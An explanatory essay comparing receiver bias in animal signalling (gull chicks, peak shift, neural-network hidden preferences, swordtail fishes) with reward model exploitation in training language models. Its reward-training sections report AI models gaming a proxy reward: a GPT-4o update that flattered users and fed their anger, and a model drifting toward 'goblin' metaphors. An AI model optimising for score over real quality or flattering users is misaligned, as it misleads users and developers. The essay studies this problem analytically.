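# Receiver bias in animal signalling as a model of reward model exploitation

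## What are receiver bias and reward model exploitation, and why compare them?

In the study of animal communication, receiver bias is a tendency, present before any signal exploited it, to respond more strongly to some stimuli than to others. Reward model exploitation is a problem in training language models. Developers score the language model's answers with an automatic judge, called the reward model, and the language model learns to write answers that score higher without being better.

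In splitfins, a group of freshwater fishes, males have a yellow band on the tail that looks like a damselfly larva, which females eat. Females respond to the band as they would to food. The bands also harm females by distracting them from real prey, according to *Sensory trap leads to reliable communication without a shift in nonsexual responses*.

In the language model case, ChatGPT's models began mentioning goblins in metaphors, more often with each generation. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced the habit to a reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this signal tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without them. The habit also spread to answers written without the Nerdy setting.

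### Signals, cues and biased receivers

Animals need to know things they cannot measure directly, such as whether a stranger is dangerous, so they monitor cues. A cue is a feature, such as a predator's height, that animals use as information although it did not evolve to inform them. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 1 Summary*, from a textbook on animal communication, points out that cues only correlate with the conditions that matter, so the information they give is usually imperfect.

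A signal is a trait or act that evolved because it changes the behaviour of another animal. The sender produces the signal, and the receiver responds to it. *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication* (Smit, 2016) follows a stricter definition, favoured by some biologists, which also requires that the receiver's response evolved to be affected by the signal. If only the response evolved to be affected, the stimulus is a cue, and if only the sender's behaviour evolved to affect the receiver, the result is coercion, as when one animal pushes another. By this definition, the first splitfin with a yellow tail was coercing females, because they had evolved to chase larvae, not tails. The looser definition suits the study of receiver bias better because it covers this early stage.

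Many signals begin without exploitation. A dog bares its teeth before it bites, and rivals that noticed the teeth could flee or threaten back in time. Selection on both parties then turned the bared teeth into a threat display. Biologists call this process ritualisation, and Smit reports that it has produced more animal signals than the manipulation of receivers' senses has. Receiver bias is therefore a real source of new signals, but apparently not the usual one. Many signals are also honest in the statistical sense that, on average, they give the receiver true and useful information.

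Pre-existing bias is the most general of three overlapping terms for how signals come to fit a receiver's biases. The receiver's senses or brain already favour certain stimuli, and a new trait that happens to match them spreads. The bias can have almost any origin. It may serve another purpose, such as finding food, or be left over from a purpose it no longer serves. It may also be an accident of how nervous systems are built, or result from a mutation that selection never removed.

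Sensory exploitation is the narrower idea that evolution tunes a sender's existing traits to the receiver's sense organs. For example, male túngara frogs call at frequencies that strongly stimulate the female's hearing.

In a sensory trap, a signal mimics a cue from another context, such as food, and triggers the receiver's response to that cue. The splitfin's tail band works this way, but the response need not be attraction. *Choosing a mate in a high predation environment* describes a cricket whose males sing much like the bats that hunt them. The female startles at the sound, her legs shake the leaf under her, and the male finds her by the movement.

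The boundaries between these terms are loose and reflect what different biologists were studying more than any sharp division in nature. The word "trap" can also mislead, because the receiver is not always harmed. Male cockroaches offer females a sugary secretion at a stage when the females are feeding heavily to make eggs. *Nutritional condition affects tergal gland secretion and courtship success of male cockroaches* treats this as a sensory trap, yet the female does get the sugar. A claim that a signal exploits a bias therefore needs separate evidence from a claim that it harms the receiver.

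Biases can also affect how a receiver responds to stimuli outside its experience. A supernormal stimulus is an exaggerated or artificial stimulus that gets a stronger response than the natural one. A hidden preference is a strong response to a stimulus the receiver has never met, and it results from how the recogniser developed. If a signal harms receivers, they may change so that it harms them less. Such a change is called a counter-adaptation, whether it happens through evolution or retraining.

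### Training a policy against a reward model

A language model gives every possible answer to a prompt some probability. The model being trained is called the policy when it is treated as a rule for producing outputs. Developers want it to give answers that are correct, useful and safe, and this goal is called the true reward. Nobody can write that goal down as a formula, and people cannot read and grade every answer that training produces. So developers collect a limited number of judgements and train a network, called the reward model, to predict them.

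The judgements usually come in pairs. A judge, human or AI, sees a prompt with two answers, A and B, and picks the better one. The reward model reads the prompt and one answer and returns a single number, r. To connect the numbers with the choices, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that statisticians devised for ranking things from paired comparisons:

P(judge prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

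Dividing through by exp(r(A)) gives 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))], so only the gap between the two scores matters. The predicted chance that judges will choose A is 50% if the scores are equal, about 73% if A scores one point higher, and about 95% if A scores three points higher. Training adjusts the network to make the judges' recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log P(chosen answer beats rejected answer) over all the pairs.

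This procedure doesn't tie the score to the judges' reasons. If judges mostly picked the longer answer because longer answers were mostly more thorough, the network could predict their choices quite well by scoring length, and padding would raise the score just as thoroughness does. The pairs also constrain the network only on the kinds of answer that judges saw, so its score for anything very different is an extrapolation.

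Once the reward model exists, developers optimise the policy against it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the loop, which repeats many times. The language model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely. Companies often combine several reward signals, and the weight given to each shapes the model's behaviour.

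Developers usually add a brake. KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far the trained policy's outputs have moved from those of the starting model. For each answer y that the policy writes, take the logarithm of π(y)/π₀(y), where π(y) is the answer's probability under the policy and π₀(y) its probability under the starting model. The average of these logarithms is the KL divergence. Training then maximises:

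average reward model score − β × KL divergence

The constant β sets how strongly training penalises moving away from π₀. In the exact solution, the best policy gives each answer y a probability proportional to π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β). So if one answer scores a point higher than another, ideal training multiplies the odds in its favour by exp(1/β), which is about 2.7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1.

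The solution also shows that the KL penalty limits how far the policy moves but does not distinguish real improvements from exploitation of the reward model. The solution contains the score r but not the true reward, so an extra point of score shifts an answer's odds by the same factor whether the point comes from a better answer or from a quirk of the reward model.

Reward model exploitation is a rise in the reward model's score that brings no gain, or a loss, in true reward. Nobody can observe true reward directly, so experimenters use a trusted "gold" scorer in its place and check whether its score diverges from the reward model's.

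Evidence from outside the laboratory is less clear. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and fuel their anger. Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and notes that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. If so, the bias began with the human judges and training passed it on. But OpenAI changed several things at once and offered only an early assessment. In the goblin case, OpenAI does not specify whether a trained network produced the Nerdy signal. Both cases show a policy following a skewed reward, but neither is a controlled test of a reward model.

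### Lining the two up

The comparison pairs the parts as follows.

| Animal signalling | Language model training | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Policy | Produces the traits or outputs |
| Receiver | Reward model | Responds more strongly to some than to others |
| Receiver's fitness | True reward | What the response ought to serve |
| Selection on receivers | Retraining by developers | Alters the response when it does harm |

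Selection among senders corresponds to updates to the policy. Males whose tails attract females leave more offspring, just as answers that score well become more probable. Neither process requires an intention to deceive.

Fitness and true reward are a looser match. A female splitfin that chases a tail loses a meal herself, but when a reward model scores a bad answer highly, users and developers bear the loss. It affects the reward model only if somebody retrains it.

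### Goodhart's law and the general account

Economists have an older name for the problem with scores, Goodhart's law. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a reliable statistical pattern tends to break down when people start using it for control. People now usually state the law more simply: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

That slogan covers several different failures, which Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, sort into four kinds:

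- Regressional: whoever selects for an imperfect measure also selects for its noise.
- Extremal: selection pushes into a region where the old relation between measure and goal no longer holds.
- Causal: the person using the measure intervenes in a way that breaks its link with the goal.
- Adversarial: somebody with different goals exploits the measure.

The difference between regressional and extremal failure matters here. In the simplest case, the measure equals the goal plus independent random noise. If the goal and the noise are both normally distributed around zero with equal variance, an item that measures ten has an expected true value of five, which is still better than the two expected of an item that measures four. This kind of noise makes gains smaller than they look but doesn't turn them into losses. For true reward to fall while the score climbs, something else has to go wrong,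 and extremal failure is an obvious candidate. A supernormal stimulus looks like an animal example, because the receiver's rule works well on natural objects and badly on an exaggerated one.

In 2020 McCoy and Haig, in *Embryo Selection and Mate Choice*, brought Goodhart's law into ecology. They compare mate choice to a high-stakes school examination, in which teachers teach to the test and scores stop tracking education. They argue that mothers' screening of embryos works the same way. One of their examples is the long-tailed dance fly, whose males prefer females with swollen abdomens, ordinarily a sign of well-developed eggs. Just before the mating swarm, females swallow air and inflate pouches on the abdomen, which hides how developed their eggs are. McCoy and Haig expect arms races in which receivers add new tests as old ones become less reliable.

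In the dance fly, swollen abdomens were informative until females began to fake them. In the splitfin, the female's response to yellow, larva-shaped things originally had nothing to do with choosing a mate. A reward model plausibly has both problems. Its score tracks quality reasonably well on ordinary answers, but optimizing the policy against the score can weaken that link. The model may also have biases from its own training that had little to do with quality. Goodhart's law implies that the score will become less reliable under this pressure, but knowing the reward model's biases might be more help in predicting which kinds of answers the policy will shift toward.

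John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) offer a general account of all such failures in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*. (McCoy is also an author of this paper, so the two are not independent.) In their account, a regulator pursues a goal by rewarding or selecting agents according to a proxy, an output or property of the agents that approximates the goal. Their opening example is Hanoi in 1902, where French officials who wanted fewer rats paid a bounty on rat tails. Tailless rats soon appeared in the streets, perhaps because people had left them alive to breed, and some residents began farming rats. The officials were the regulator, the residents were the agents, and the tails were the proxy.

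John and colleagues give three reasons for using a proxy. Regulators often cannot observe the goal, they cannot foresee every consequence of what agents do, and they have to choose between options. Choosing consistently requires ranking the options, which amounts to giving each one something like a single number, as a reward model does.

On their account, pressure towards failure arises when two conditions hold. First, agents with more of the proxy must gain rewards or leave more descendants. Second, the system must be complex enough to contain many causal routes to the proxy that are partly independent of the goal. Selection will then tend to find the easy routes, even if the agents understand nothing and variation is random. Mate choice and policy training both appear to meet these conditions. In policy training, every update depends on the score, and a language model can vary an answer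 in a great many ways.

Pressure on a proxy does not always make it fail, though. Some proxies are so tightly causally linked to the goal that agents cannot easily fake them. John and colleagues also argue that divergence between proxy and goal stays limited when the regulator itself is under selection, as a female is if bad choices leave her with fewer offspring.

This lends some support to the comparison between receivers and reward models, but less than it might seem. John and colleagues concede that nobody has rigorously tested their claim that proxy and goal become less likely to coincide as causal complexity grows. Their examples also range from body counts in the Vietnam War to newborn marsupials racing for a teat, and we can't learn much about any two cases from a scheme that fits so many.

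The roles also differ between cases. In mate choice, the female is the regulator and the male's signal is the proxy, whereas in policy training the developers look more like the regulator and the reward model's score is the proxy. The goal is also open to dispute in the animal case. A peahen that picks a showy mate may have showy sons who attract many females, so the tail could be a good guide to her fitness even if it doesn't indicate health.

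The idea that receiver bias and reward model exploitation share a structure is a hypothesis, and it has to predict more than a gap between score and quality, because Goodhart's law already predicts that. If reward models resemble biased receivers, researchers should be able to find a bias in a reward model before any policy has trained against it. The policy should then drift towards that specific bias, and changing the reward model should redirect the drift. If the gap is mostly the noise that any imperfect measure has, the biology adds little beyond vocabulary.

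## Why do receivers respond most strongly to things they have never met?

If a receiver's bias is older than the signals that exploit it, something else must have produced it. Ethologists, who study animal behaviour mostly in natural settings, found the first clear cases by offering animals objects unlike any real parent or egg. Experimental psychologists found a similar effect in animals they had trained themselves, and in the 1990s biologists looked for it in small neural networks. Their explanations overlap a good deal. A recogniser is shaped by a limited range of stimuli but has to respond somehow to everything else, so its strongest response may fall outside that range.

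### Gull chicks and giant eggs

An adult herring gull has a yellow bill with a red patch on the lower half. Newly hatched chicks peck at the patch, and the parent regurgitates food. The Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen showed chicks cardboard models of gull heads and counted their pecks. In 1950 he and his colleague Perdeck reported that chicks pecked most at an object that hardly looked like a gull, a long, thin, red rod with three white rings near the tip.

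Tinbergen and Perdeck did not test the difference statistically, but Ross-Smith (2009) did so in a closely related species, in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*. Ross-Smith showed three models in random order to 31 chicks that had hatched in an incubator and had never seen a parent: a flat card head in profile, a card head as it looks from below, and a striped red rod 3 mm thick. The chicks pecked the rod 21.7 times per 30 seconds, the profile 17.1 times and the view from below 16.2 times.

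A card head was as new to these chicks as a rod. Their ancestors had seen many gull heads but no striped rods. The preference therefore looks inherited, but it cannot be an adaptation to rods.

Ross-Smith then added the rod's features to the ordinary head one at a time and tried the results on 22 other chicks.

| Model | Pecks per 30 seconds |
|---|---|
| Ordinary head | 10.4 |
| Head with a thin bill | 10.5 |
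| Head with a long bill | 11.1 |
| Head with a red bill and yellow patch | 13.9 |
| Head with three white stripes on the bill | 17.1 |
| Striped red rod | 20.9 |

The four separate gains add up to about 10.9 pecks, close to the rod's lead of 10.5 over the ordinary head. The chick seems to add up its responses to separate features without checking whether the whole object resembles a bill. A receiver that works like this is easy to overstimulate, because an object can combine features that never occur together in nature.

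The result was less clear in a companion experiment, in which Ross-Smith showed chicks heads with three of the rod's four features. The ordinary head drew 20.1 pecks, not significantly different from the rod's 22.0. Ross-Smith suggests that chicks reach a ceiling once enough of the rod's features are present, but this can't explain the score of the ordinary head, which had none of the added features. The rod clearly drew more pecks than the ordinary head in two of the three experiments. More of a feature did not always draw more pecks, either. Among rods from 1 to 12 mm thick, chicks pecked most at those of 3 and 4.5 mm.

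Tinbergen and Perdeck thought gull chicks respond to rods because a chick crouching in the nest sees the bill from below, where the red patch looks long and narrow. But chicks responded poorly to the view from below, which counts against that explanation. Ross-Smith found some support for a different idea, that chicks respond to rods because of a preference for food. Chicks tended to choose food items that were red, thin or striped, and worms can be all three. Conover and Miller had also noticed in 1981 that gull chicks peep at model heads but stay fairly quiet in front of rods, even while pecking hard at them. Chicks may therefore be responding to the rod as an exaggerated worm rather than an exaggerated parent. But Ross-Smith could not rule out that the preference is a by-product of how the chick's nervous system works.

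The bias seems to be older than the red patch on the herring gull's bill. Adult laughing gulls have no such patch. In *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks at Models of the Parental Head*, Jack Hailman describes showing their chicks cardboard heads of several species. The chicks pecked at the bill tip on the model of their own species, and at both the bill tip and the patch on the model of an American herring gull.

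In Tinbergen's original data, chicks pecked most at a black patch, although most textbooks repeat his claim that they prefer red. Machteld (2013), a biologist whose PhD adviser was Carel ten Cate, recounts how ten Cate discovered the mismatch after coming by Tinbergen's old data sheets at Leiden University. Tinbergen blamed his design, since he had presented the red-patched model more often than any other, and he later adjusted the figures. Over the years his account changed until he was describing an experiment he had never carried out.

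*Tinbergen revisited* (ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues, 2009) tested both versions with replicas of the original models. When chicks saw the red-patched model more often than the others, as in Tinbergen's experiment, it did not rank first. When they saw all the models equally often, it did, and the others kept their order. Tinbergen's conclusion was right, but his data had not shown it. The replication covers only the patch, not the rod. Chicks lose interest in what they see too often, so a receiver's ranking of stimuli depends partly on how often each one appears.

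Gull chicks show a bias even among red spots of natural size. In *Begging response of gull chicks to the red spot*, Velando, Kim and Noguera (2013) varied the spot on a dummy head only within that range, and this strongly changed how hard the chicks begged.

Eggs are the other textbook case. Oystercatchers, for example, will choose a giant model egg over their own. The most thorough work was on herring gulls, by Tinbergen's pupil Gerard Baerends, who spent twelve breeding seasons on the problem with Rudi Drent and others. According to the University of Groningen, he made about two hundred fake eggs, some of them square or enormous, and swapped them for real ones in a colony on Terschelling. According to Ruwet (1999), in *L'univers du goéland argenté (Larus argentatus)*, the group improved on Tinbergen's methods by giving each bird a choice between two dummies, which let them isolate the cues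 gulls use to recognise an egg.

In the university's account, the gulls' response depended heavily on an egg's shape and size and hardly at all on its colour and spots. Ross-Smith, citing the same group, lists both colour and size among the features of eggs that can be supernormal, so the effect of colour is less settled than the university's account implies. The preference for size is easier to explain. No wild gull ever had to choose between its own egg and one several times as big, so there was plausibly little selection for an upper limit on the preference.

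### Peak shift

Psychologists can train an animal to have this kind of bias. They reward it for responding to one stimulus, such as a tone of a certain pitch, but not for responding to another tone close to it in pitch. When they then test the animal on a range of pitches, it often shows peak shift, responding most to a pitch that was not used in training and that lies beyond the rewarded one, on the side away from the unrewarded one.

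The usual explanation resembles one that, according to Kamo (2000), in *Neural Network Models in Evolutionary Ecology*, Spence proposed in 1937. Reward creates a willingness to respond that is greatest at the rewarded value and fades on either side. Lack of reward creates a reluctance that fades in the same way around the unrewarded value. What the animal does is the difference between the two. Suppose that the experimenter rewards the animal at 10 and not at 8, and that its response to a stimulus of value x is

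response(x) = exp(−(x − 10)²/8) − 0.6 · exp(−(x − 8)²/8)

The first term is the willingness, which equals 1 at the rewarded value, x = 10. The second is the reluctance, which is 60% as strong and is centred on x = 8. The response at x = 10 is therefore 1 − 0.6 × exp(−0.5), or about 0.64.

Now move x slightly above 10. The willingness curve is flat at its top, so a small step costs almost nothing. The reluctance curve is still falling steeply there, so the same step removes a useful amount of reluctance. The total response therefore rises, and it keeps rising until the loss from the first curve matches the gain from the second. Setting the slope to zero gives

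x − 10 = 0.6 · (x − 8) · exp(4.5 − x/2)

which holds at about x = 10.7. The response there is about 0.70, some 10% stronger than at the value the experimenter actually rewarded. There is a kind of sense in this. A stimulus at 10.7 is less likely than one at 10 to be an 8 that the animal has misjudged.

The shift depends on the two training values being close. If the unrewarded value were 4 instead of 8, the reluctance it produces would fade almost to nothing by 10, and the peak would lie at about 10.04. In real animals, too, peak shift disappears when the two stimuli are very different.

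In *A century of generalization*, Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003) reviewed how animals respond to new stimuli and found no difference in principle between peak shift and supernormal responses. The same patterns appeared in insects, fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals, whether the response was learned, as in a trained pigeon, or inherited, as in a newly hatched gull.

The kind of change in the stimulus did matter. When a change rearranges stimulation on the sense organ but keeps the total amount constant, responses peak close to the familiar stimulus, as in the worked example, and the peak is not much higher than the response to the familiar stimulus. When a change adds stimulation, as when a sound gets louder, the response often keeps rising, and some new stimuli get a much stronger response than anything familiar.

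People are a partial exception. *Rule-based generalization and peak shift in the presence of simple relational rules* (2018) reports that after this sort of training, people's responses usually keep rising in one direction, as if they had worked out a rule such as "the higher, the better". In the two colour experiments of *Peak shift and rules in human generalization* (2018), people's responses closely followed the rules they said they were using. A peak in the group's average could therefore come from combining people who follow different rules, even if few of them show a shifted peak individually.

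### Scores that keep rising

A linear discriminator, the simplest kind of learned classifier, applies a rule like "the higher, the better". It multiplies each feature of a stimulus by a weight, adds the results and accepts the stimulus if the total is high enough. With a single feature and the same two training values, it might use the score x − 9, which is positive at 10 and negative at 8. Both receivers classify their training stimuli correctly but disagree about almost all stimuli further from the training values.

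| Stimulus value x | Peak-shift response | Linear score (x − 9) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (unrewarded) | 0.01 | −1 |
| 10 (rewarded) | 0.64 | 1 |
| 10.7 | 0.70 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 0.53 | 3 |
| 16 | 0.01 | 7 |
| 20 | 0.00 | 11 |

A sender does best with a modest exaggeration when it faces the first receiver, which stops responding if the signal goes much further. The second receiver responds more strongly to every increase, so only the effort of producing the signal limits how far the sender should exaggerate. Testing only at 8 and 10 would not show which receiver the sender had met.

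The recorded choices also don't determine how steep the linear score should be. Suppose that judges always preferred the 10 to the 8, and that training uses the Bradley–Terry formula. A score of x − 9 puts the gap between the two at 2, which gives the recorded choice a probability of about 88%. Doubling every score raises this to about 98%. A steeper line always fits these choices better, so in practice the slope depends on such things as when training stops. The steeper the line, the higher the score at 20.

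### Hidden preferences in small networks

In 1993 Magnus Enquist and Anthony Arak asked whether a neural network would develop such biases without being designed to have them. Down To Earth's *Turning on the sexually fastidious female*, a news report of the time, presented their work as filling a gap in Darwin's theory of sexual selection, which relied on choosy females but couldn't explain where their choosiness came from.

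Enquist and Arak's network, as Kamo describes it, had a "retina" of six by six cells, a middle layer of ten cells and one output cell. A strong output meant that the female accepted the male. The males were crude birds made of black squares. The network had to accept birds with tails two squares long, which stood for its own species, and reject birds with tails one square long, which stood for another. Enquist and Arak trained it by a procedure that imitates natural selection, keeping the better networks and randomly changing the strengths of their connections.

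Enquist and Arak then showed the trained networks birds that had not appeared in training. Some birds with even longer tails got a stronger response than the correct species did. They concluded that any recogniser formed in this way will have such preferences. In a companion paper the same year, they called these preferences hidden because they have no effect until a stimulus that triggers them happens to appear. If a mutation gave a male a longer tail, females would already have a preference for it.

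Two recognisers can be equally accurate and still have different hidden preferences. Suppose that every male of the right species has a long tail and a bright breast, and that males of the wrong species have neither. Code each feature as 1 or 0, and let the score be

a × tail + b × breast

Any weights a (for the tail) and b (for the breast) that add up to 1 will give the right species a score of 1 and the wrong species a score of 0, so the training examples don't determine which pair the recogniser ends up with. That depends on its history, including its starting weights and the mutations that happened to occur. A male with an enormous tail, coded as 3, and a dull breast, coded as 0, would score 3 with a = 1 and b = 0, well above any normal male, but 0 with a = 0 and b = 1. Two populations that evolve to recognise the same males could therefore favour quite different novelties.

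### Do the networks tell us about animals?

Masashi Kamo and two colleagues rebuilt Enquist and Arak's network in 1998 and did not reproduce the result. They kept a population of 20 networks. In each generation they showed every network 50 birds of the right species, 50 of the wrong one and 50 random patterns. A network gained a point for accepting a right bird and lost one for accepting anything else. The researchers then copied the ten best networks twice each, with mutations. After 10,000 generations the networks accepted the right species 98.1% of the time and the wrong one 2.6% of the time. They often accepted birds with a tail three squares long, but significantly less often than birds of the right species. When the researchers used grey squares to make tails of intermediate length, the response still peaked at exactly two squares, the length of the right species' tail.

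Kamo concluded that Enquist and Arak were "completely wrong", probably because they had not trained their networks thoroughly. But they had not described their procedure in enough detail for anyone to be sure.

This seriously weakens the idea that supernormal responses are inevitable. But Kamo's other results fit fairly well with the broader claim that training does not fully determine responses to new stimuli. Those responses depended heavily on the random patterns that the networks had to reject. When these patterns contained only two black squares each, the networks accepted birds with overlong wings nearly as often as the right species. When Kamo left the random patterns out, responses to all unfamiliar images were higher, although the networks still told the two species apart. However, separately evolved networks behaved almost identically on the images Kamo tried, despite having completely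 different connection strengths. Equally accurate networks therefore may, but need not, differ in their hidden preferences.

Kamo also found a hidden preference in networks modelled loosely on the ear. He trained them to accept single notes with their natural overtones and to reject noise. They came to favour consonant chords over dissonant ones, although the training had included no chords.

Marian Dawkins and Tim Guilford had made a more general objection in 1995. They argued that networks this small may not work like animal recognition in the ways that matter, and so cannot establish general principles about perception. In their view, the networks' responses to exaggerated signals may only superficially resemble peak shift or supernormal responses. Enquist and Arak had also reported that networks come to respond more strongly to symmetrical patterns when they must recognise an object from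 many angles. Dawkins and Guilford suspected that this was an artefact of the set-up, since real animals probably solve the problem of changing viewpoints by other means. They did not object to more sophisticated networks that capture known properties of real visual systems.

John Endler and Alexandra Basolo replied in 1998 that the complaint about simplicity missed the point, because the models were meant to capture a few properties common to all sensory systems. They argued that even the simplest network could end up preferring traits quite unlike anything it had evolved to recognise. They called the complaint "actually a compliment", because unexpected biases should become more likely and more extensive as a network gains dimensions and connections.

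The reply works as a defence of the modest claim that hidden preferences can exist, but a toy network with a six-by-six retina is poor evidence of which preferences a particular animal has. The reply's point about complexity is also plausible, since a recogniser with more features has more ways to fit the same examples. However, a bigger recogniser may also learn from many more examples, which would leave it fewer ways to fit them all.

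The better answer to Dawkins and Guilford is to test a network's predictions on animals. Phelps, Ryan and Rand (2001), in *Vestigial preference functions in neural networks and túngara frogs*, did this with túngara frogs. They gave artificial networks different evolutionary histories and found that a bias emerged towards calls resembling those of the frog's ancestors. They then played calls to live females, which showed a strong bias towards sounds like the call the researchers had reconstructed for a recent ancestor.

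No living female had heard that call, though her ancestors presumably had. The preference is therefore a leftover, which is a less dramatic finding than a preference for a call no frog had ever produced. It is still good evidence that a recogniser's past affects its response to stimuli outside its present experience, and that a network can help predict how. However, the ancestral call is an estimate that nobody can check against the real one.

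Females of the cricket species *Anurogryllus muticus* respond to the normal rhythm of the male's song and also to a rhythm with twice the normal period. Mann, Erregger and colleagues (2025) tested three minimal models, and only one, a single nerve cell whose membrane oscillates, could explain both responses. They could also reproduce the behaviour in a simplified model of the cricket's song-recognition network by adding a mechanism that the full network contains but that other species hardly need for recognising songs. Songs with rhythms between the two work less well, so the extra response is not to an exaggeration of the normal song, and hidden preferences do not always lie just beyond the familiar stimulus.

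A bias formed in one context may carry over only weakly to another. Many accounts of signal evolution assume that a preference formed in feeding will carry over to mating. *A Test of the Critical Assumption of the Sensory Bias Model* (Fuller, 2009) examined this assumption in neural networks. Selecting networks for a preference for food of a certain colour also increased their preference for mates of that colour, but the effect was small and inconsistent. When Fuller selected on both preferences at once, they evolved independently. A shared network can let a preference spill over, but the effect may be small, so biologists have to show it case by case in the field.

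A good match between a signal and a receiver is also easy to overinterpret. The review *Neurophysiology goes wild* points out that even a perfect fit between a nerve cell's tuning and a feature of a signal does not prove that the tuning evolved for that feature.

### What training leaves open

A reward model is much larger than any of these networks, but its scores for answers unlike those the judges saw are also extrapolations. These scores can vary with the network's design, its starting weights and the order of its training examples. Two reward models may rank nearly every ordinary pair of answers the same way but rank a very strange pair differently, which is one reason developers sometimes combine several in an ensemble.

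High accuracy on held-out pairs doesn't show that a reward model will judge unusual answers well, because those pairs usually come from the same source as the training pairs. Kamo's networks learned to tell the two species apart in training but later accepted overlong wings. The set of things they had to reject had changed. Similarly, if all the rejected answers in a preference dataset are reasonably competent, the reward model gets no direct evidence that a bizarre answer deserves a low score.

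A bizarre answer may still get a low or unremarkable score, as most of the odd birds that Kamo tried did. Researchers found the gull's rod and the cricket's second rhythm by looking for such cases, and nobody reports the far more numerous objects that chicks ignored. A random strange answer is therefore probably harmless, but policy training keeps whatever scores well, so it can find the rare exceptions. Collecting more pairs of the usual sort may not prevent this. In the worked example, no number of extra comparisons between 8 and 10 would show whether the receiver's response at 20 is nothing or 11.

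## What shows that signals evolved to exploit biases already there?

Gull chicks prefer a striped rod to a gull's head, although no gull has a bill like the rod, so a bias can exist without any signal that exploits it. To show that a real signal began by exploiting a bias, biologists have to infer the order in which the two evolved. If males have long tails and females prefer them, the preference may have evolved before the tails, after them, or together with them.

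Alexandra Basolo, who with John Endler defended the use of simple neural networks, also proposed four criteria for a convincing case:

1. The trait and the preference both exist, and females use the trait in choosing mates.
2. The trait was absent in the species' ancestors, or present only in a primitive form.
3. The ancestors already had the preference.
4. A known bias in the senses or brain predicts the direction of the preference.

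Preferences leave no fossils, so most of the evidence comes from comparing related living species. If females of a related species prefer a trait that their own males lack, they may have inherited the preference from an ancestor whose males lacked the trait too. But the species may instead have lost a trait its ancestors had, so the argument depends on having the right family tree.

The best-known cases meet the criteria unevenly.

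| Signal | Used in mate choice | Absent in ancestors | Preference is older | Predicted by a known bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swordtail's sword | Yes | Disputed within the genus | Probably | Disputed |
| Túngara frog's "chuck" | Yes | Probably | Disputed, probably not | Disputed, probably not |
| Water mite's leg trembling | Yes | Probably | Probably | Yes, response to prey |
| Fiddler crab's pillars and hoods | Yes | Probably | Plausible | Yes, response to danger |
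| Guppy's orange spots | Yes | Not shown | Not shown | Yes, attraction to orange objects |
| Estrildid finch's white dots | Not tested | Very likely | Weak evidence | Weak evidence |

### Swordtails

Swordtails are small freshwater fishes of the genus *Xiphophorus*. The lower edge of the male's tail fin extends into a coloured spike, the sword, and female green swordtails prefer males with longer swords. The genus also includes the platyfishes, most of which have no sword. In 1990 Basolo attached artificial swords to male platyfish and found that female platyfish spent more time with these males than with ordinary ones.

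According to the family tree that biologists then used, the platyfishes had branched off before the sword evolved. Platyfish females therefore seemed to have kept a preference for swords from a time when no male in the genus had one, and the case went into textbooks.

The tree was based mostly on anatomy, and four of the seven features that grouped the swordtails together were features of the sword itself. Using such a tree to work out when the sword arose is close to circular. In 1994 Meyer, Morrissey and Schartl built a new tree from the DNA of all 22 species then recognised (*Recurrent origin of a sexually selected trait in Xiphophorus fishes*). On their tree the platyfishes are placed among relatives with swords, and the common ancestor of the whole genus probably had a sword. If so, platyfish females may like swords because their ancestors had them. Hormone treatment also makes males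 of several platyfish species grow longer tail fins, which suggests they still have the genes for a sword.

The 1994 analysis favoured a sworded ancestor only narrowly, though. Biologists often prefer the history in which a trait appeared or disappeared the fewest times. A sworded ancestor required four changes and a swordless one required five. The difference was also one change when Meyer and colleagues classified short and long swords separately.

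Later trees strengthened their case. *Comprehensive phylogenetic analysis of all species of swordtails and platies* (Kang, Schartl and colleagues, 2013) covered all 26 known species and used both a statistical method and simple counting. The statistical method gave a sworded ancestor a proportional likelihood of 0.92 to 0.996. The counting results varied more, depending on whether a short or colourless extension counted as a sword, but none favoured a swordless ancestor.

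Du, Ricci and colleagues (2024), in *Phylogenomic analyses of all species of swordtail fishes*, repeated the analysis with whole genomes. They concluded that platyfishes had lost the sword while females kept the preference, and that this pattern is "not compatible" with a pre-existing bias. The first conclusion looks sound, but the second doesn't follow from it. If platyfishes lost the sword, we can no longer use their preference to work out whether the sword or the preference came first, but that doesn't show that the sword did.

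Better evidence comes from outside the genus. No male in the closely related genus *Priapella* has a sword, but Basolo found that *Priapella* females prefer males of their own species with swords attached. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that this again tends to support the pre-existing bias, but means it originated earlier. Ord reports in a 2026 review, *Mechanistic constraint and evolutionary history matter for the origin of innovation*, that females of two molly species, which belong to the same family, also preferred males with swords that researchers had digitally added to video.

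Basolo (2002), in *Female discrimination against sworded males in a poeciliid fish*, found that females of *Heterandria bimaculata*, another swordless species, preferred males without swords. This exception matters because *Heterandria* and *Priapella* are probably the two genera closest to *Xiphophorus*. It still seems most likely that the preference for swords is old and that *Heterandria* later lost or reversed it, but opposite preferences in two related genera cannot establish this alone.

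Biologists also disagree about what the bias is. Ord argues that females prefer large males rather than swords in particular, and that a sword makes a male look longer without his having to grow a bigger body. In a 1998 video experiment, Gil Rosenthal and Christopher Evans found that female green swordtails preferred a male with his sword to the same male without it. The preference disappeared when the researchers enlarged the swordless male to make up for the missing length.

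A preference for size explains the response to swords less well in *Priapella*. In *Evolutionary change in a receiver bias*, Basolo (1998) measured how strongly green swordtail and *Priapella* females responded to sword length and body size. Green swordtail females responded about equally to the two. *Priapella* females responded to swords but showed no preference for bigger bodies, so an ancestral preference for size cannot be the whole explanation.

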